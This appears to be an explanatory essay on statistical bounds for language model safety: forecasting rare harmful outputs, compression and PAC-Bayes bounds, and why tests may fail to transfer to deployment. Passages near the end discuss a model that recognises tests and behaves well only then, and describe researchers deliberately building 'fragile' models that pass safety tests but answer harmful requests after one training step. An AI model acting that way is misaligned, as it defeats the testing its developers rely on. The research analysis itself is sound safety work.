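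Suppose the worst 1% of prompts have elicitation probabilities of at least $10^{-6}$, and the worst 0.1% have at least $10^{-4}$. A tenfold increase in the number of prompts then shrinks the negative exponent from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. If the same ratio holds for two more tenfold increases, the exponent falls to 2.67 and then to 1.78, so the forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts is $10^{-1.78}$, or 1.7%.

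Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their combinations of test size and deployment size, they did so 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

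A low risk on each prompt also adds up over many prompts. Jones and colleagues used 1,000 test prompts to forecast the chance that at least one of many prompts produces a harmful answer. Their forecasts had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample behave as the sample grows. The forecast therefore relies on another limit theorem, applied here to ten data points. Jones and colleagues checked it against larger samples, as Geyer recommends. Their checks covered deployments up to a thousand times the size of the test, but a popular model answers billions of prompts.

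The method also needs accurate elicitation probabilities, which take many samples to measure when they are small. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) addresses this with importance sampling. The researchers steer a copy of the model towards harmful answers, sample from the copy, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. If an answer has a probability of one in a million under the original and 10% under the copy, each appearance counts as 0.00001 of an answer. The estimate can still be too low if the copy rarely writes some of the original's harmful answers.

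### Paying for the choice of model

In a held-out test, the developer fixes the model before drawing the prompts. If the developer instead tries 20 versions on the same 3,000 prompts and releases one that had no failures, the choice resembles tossing a thousand coins ten times each and picking one that landed heads every time. To allow for this selection, the developer can divide the 5% risk among the 20 versions, which raises the bound on the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to $\ln(400)/3{,}000$, or about 1 in 500.

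Training selects one model from a vast number of candidates. Bounds calculated from training data have to account for this selection, and classical bounds do so by covering every model that the network could represent. They rely on uniform convergence and measure the flexibility of the whole class, using the VC dimension or something similar. Large networks are flexible enough to fit random labels perfectly. Their training error is then zero while their true error is no better than guessing, so a bound that covers every network in the class and every distribution can't be small. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that classical bounds are often vacuous for language models given the available data, as are many standard bounds on their weights.

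Researchers tried to restrict the class to networks that training was likely to find, such as those whose weights stay close to their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested bounds of this type on networks that recognise handwritten digits. In their main experiment, ten times as much data reduced the test error by about 63% but made the bounds almost five times larger. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

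They then proved that in some cases no restriction of the class helps. In their simplest example, an input has a few informative coordinates and a large number $D$ of random ones, and its label $y$ is $1$ or $-1$. Training on $m$ examples produces a linear classifier that is correct when $y$ times its output is positive. This product is approximately:

| Input | $y$ times the output |
|---|---|
| Training example | $4+32=36$ |
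| New example | $4$, give or take $32\sqrt{m/D}$ |
| Training example with its random coordinates reversed | $4-32=-28$ |

The 4 comes from the informative coordinates. The 32 appears because the classifier has memorised the random coordinates of its training examples. If $D$ is a thousand times $m$, the random part for a new example is typically about 1, and the classifier misclassifies about 4 new examples in 100,000.

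But if the signs of the random coordinates are flipped in every training example, the trained classifier gets all of the examples wrong. The flipped dataset is exactly as probable as the original because those coordinates are distributed symmetrically around zero. Uniform convergence requires a single collection of nearly all datasets on which every classifier in the class has similar training and true errors. This fails even if the class contains only the accurate classifiers that training returns. If their true error is at most $\varepsilon$, the best possible uniform convergence bound on the gap between training and true error is at least $1-\varepsilon$. Nagarajan and Kolter also trained a two-layer neural network, 100,000 units wide, on a different task and found a similar dataset on which it got every example wrong.

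Deleting the memorised part leaves a classifier with few parameters, a low error and a small bound. But the bound applies to the simplified classifier, and the proof rules out using uniform convergence to extend it to the original.

### Short descriptions of large models

A compression bound pays less for a model that has a short description. Fix a code before seeing the data, in which no codeword is the beginning of another, and let $L(h)$ be the number of bits needed to specify model $h$. Give each model a share $2^{-L(h)}$ of the total risk $\delta$. These shares add up to at most one, so with probability at least $1-\delta$, every model satisfies

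$$R(h)\le\hat R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{L(h)\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $R$ is the true error and $\hat R$ the error on $n$ independent training examples. If the model makes no training errors, a stronger bound holds:

$$R(h)\le\frac{L(h)\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

With $L=0$, this is the rule of three. Choosing one of 20 versions adds about 4.3 bits to the description. With a million examples and a 10,000-bit description, the first formula allows a gap of 0.059 between training error and true error. With 64 billion bits, enough to store a billion parameters at 64 bits each, it allows a gap of about 149, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1.

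PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") generalise this idea. They apply to a model drawn at random from a distribution that depends on the data, and they replace the description length with the KL divergence between that distribution and one fixed in advance.

Lotfi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, compressed GPT-2, an early language model. Under their best bound for sequences of 1,024 tokens, the compressed model's first guess at the next token is wrong at most 96.17% of the time. Random guessing is wrong 99.99% of the time, so the bound is not vacuous but very weak. The same method gave a vacuous bound for the original model.

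One obstacle was the small number of independent examples. A language model can have hundreds of times more parameters than there are documents in its training data. The documents contain many tokens, however, and *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) counts those instead. Tokens in a text are not independent, so the paper uses an inequality for sequences in which each term may depend on earlier ones.

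They measure loss in nats per token. A loss of $\ell$ nats is equivalent to guessing among $e^\ell$ equally likely tokens. Their bound on the gap between training loss and expected loss is

$$C\ln V+\Sigma\sqrt C+\sqrt{2C}+\text{loss from rounding},\qquad C\approx\frac{N}{D}\,b\ln2.$$

$V$ is the size of the vocabulary, $N$ the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens, and $b$ the number of bits kept per parameter after rounding. $\Sigma$ measures how much the loss varies and can be calculated from the data. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, with 20 training tokens and 3 bits per parameter, Finzi and colleagues estimate the gap at about 1.8 nats. Adding the gap to a typical training loss of 2 nats gives a bound of 3.8 nats. A loss of 2 nats is equivalent to guessing among about 7 tokens, and a loss of 3.8 nats to guessing among about 45. A vacuous bound would be equivalent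 to guessing among all 50,000.

In tests on the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, the bound improved as the models grew. The tests excluded the largest model because it no longer worked properly after its weights were rounded.

Even after rounding, every parameter takes up bits, including those that store nothing useful. In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) instead describe how to rebuild a model by repeating its training. A student model generates random samples of text, and a teacher model, trained on real data, selects which ones the student trains on. The code records only these selections. If the two models have the same distribution over text, the first sample will do and the record takes up almost no bits. In general, the record's length in bits is about the KL divergence between the two models. Anyone with the student's starting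 weights and random seed can repeat the training from this record.

For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the record takes about one bit per parameter. Without its loss variation and rounding terms, the formula above gives a gap of 2.0 nats at 4 bits per parameter and 0.64 nats at one bit. Qiu and colleagues computed bounds for models with up to billions of parameters that were tighter than the bounds from 4-bit rounding, even assuming rounding did no damage.

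The number of bits per parameter also fell as the models grew. If that trend continues forever, the gap goes to zero. The bound for each measured model doesn't depend on this extrapolation to future models. But the bound applies only to the student, so a developer who wants a guarantee would have to deploy the student instead of the teacher, or measure how much the two differ.

### Bounds on what a model can do

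Developers train models to do more than predict the next token. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) gives bounds on the share of tasks that a four-billion-parameter model gets right after reinforcement learning. The tasks covered mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, all with answers that a program can check.

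The starting model is fixed before this training, so the code has to describe only the change in its weights. The researchers first trained a teacher in the usual way, then trained a student to imitate it while changing very few numbers, and rounded each of these to one of five values. The student kept 84 to 97% of the teacher's performance. Under their formula, a change that takes 6,000 bits to describe would lower the accuracy bound by about 7.6 percentage points, given 456,285 mathematics problems and 64 sampled answers per problem. Their actual bounds were 6 to 11% below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51% above the starting model's.

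This is a guarantee about one finished model, but a held-out test would give a tighter one. With 4,096 new problems, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 1.9 points at 95% confidence, with no need for compression. Zhu, Alur and Kang prove a similar result for labelled data from a new source, with no penalty for compression in the bound. Bounds from training data are useful when there is no fresh data, or when researchers want to know whether a model has learned general patterns or memorised its examples.

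### Prediction error is not harm

The bounds for language models concern average prediction error on text like the training text. Finzi and colleagues prove narrower bounds, on how well the model would predict if the beginnings of the training texts stayed the same and each next token were drawn again. They acknowledge that predicting well in this setting doesn't yet prove that the model would predict well on whole new texts, and that the quality of what a model writes may matter more.

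A model with low prediction error can also behave harmfully. If the training text contains instructions for making a weapon, a model that reproduces them accurately has a low loss. A low average loss can also include rare but severe failures. With the one-bit code, the smoothed model's loss on any token is at most about 14 nats. A loss that high on 1% of tokens would raise the average by about 0.14 nats, well within the 0.64 that the bound allows.

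Researchers could apply a compression bound to harm by counting harmful answers as errors. Suppose a model with a 6,000-bit change to its weights gave no harmful answers to 456,285 training prompts. The stronger formula would limit its rate of harm to about 0.9%. A held-out test of 3,000 prompts with no harmful answers would lower that limit to about 0.1%.

### When deployment differs from the test

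All these methods assume that the model's future inputs will come from the same distribution as the data. Zhu, Alur and Kang state that their bounds fail if the distribution changes, unless the developer has labelled examples from the new one. Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same source, and they don't consider attackers who change their prompts after seeing the model's answers.

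A small difference between the test prompts and real prompts can matter more than the number of tests. Suppose 1% of real prompts are of a kind the test never included. The 3,000 clean tests give no bound on the failure rate for those prompts, so the overall bound rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. More tests of the old kind can't bring it below 1%.

The model must also behave in tests as it does in use. If it can always recognise a test and behaves well only then, passing any number of tests provides no information about deployment. If it recognises nine in ten of 3,000 tests, only the other 300 are informative, and the bound on its failure rate in use rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The developer usually won't know how many tests the model recognised. Even if the bound on the average failure rate is correct, a capable model could still place its few errors where they do the most harm, as in the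 safety case for debate.

### When the weights change

A test result applies to the weights that the developer tested, and developers often update their models afterwards. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved that no black-box test, which looks only at inputs and outputs, can guarantee good behaviour after even one more training step. The theorem holds even with unlimited testing, and for any non-empty set of training examples used in the update, including harmless ones.

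The reason is that different weights can compute the same function. Take a network that multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$. With $w_1=w_2=1$ it returns its input unchanged, and so does the network with $w_1=100$ and $w_2=0.01$. No test of inputs and outputs can tell them apart. But a gradient step changes each weight in proportion to the other one. If the step size times the slope of the loss times the input is $s$, the new multiplier is

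$$(w_1-s\,w_2)(w_2-s\,w_1)=w_1w_2-s(w_1^2+w_2^2)+s^2w_1w_2.$$

With $s=0.001$, the first network now multiplies its input by 0.998 and the second by about −9.

Larger networks have matrices in place of $w_1$ and $w_2$, which leaves enough freedom to choose what happens after the update. Bakman and colleagues prove that someone can pick a forbidden answer to a particular question and rewrite a network's last layer so that the network behaves exactly as before until the update, then gives that answer. In a short summary of the work, they say that one update can release up to one fewer forbidden answers than the width of the rewritten layer.

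They also built fragile versions of two real language models. Their training rewarded good answers from the current weights and bad answers from the weights after one step on 32 harmless examples. The table gives the share of safe answers to harmful requests from a standard test set, for a model with three billion parameters:

| | Original model | Fragile model |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 97.5% | 95.4% |
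| After one step on the same 32 examples | 97.3% | 8.5% |
| After one step on similar examples | 97.3% | 9.4% |
| After one step on another set of general instructions | 98.7% | 22.3% |
| After one step on mathematics problems | 97.5% | 92.3% |

The fragile model passes the test almost as well as the original, then fails after a single training step on new examples, unless those examples differ a lot from the ones the researchers used. When the step size was ten times smaller, the researchers could not build a model that passed the test and then failed.

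Like the estimator that answers 42, these models are deliberate constructions, and Bakman and colleagues don't claim that ordinary training produces them. Other researchers have found milder failures in ordinary models, such as safety training that weakens after fine-tuning on a few harmless examples. The theorem doesn't rule out detecting fragility by inspecting the weights, or by updating a copy of the model and testing the copy.

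A developer who controls the updates can test each new version before releasing it. The rule of three then applies to the new weights, but this requires another 3,000 clean tests. For 95% confidence that the bounds for a year of weekly versions are all correct, each version needs about 6,950 clean tests. A developer who publishes the weights can't test every version, because anyone who downloads them can update the model on examples the developer never sees.
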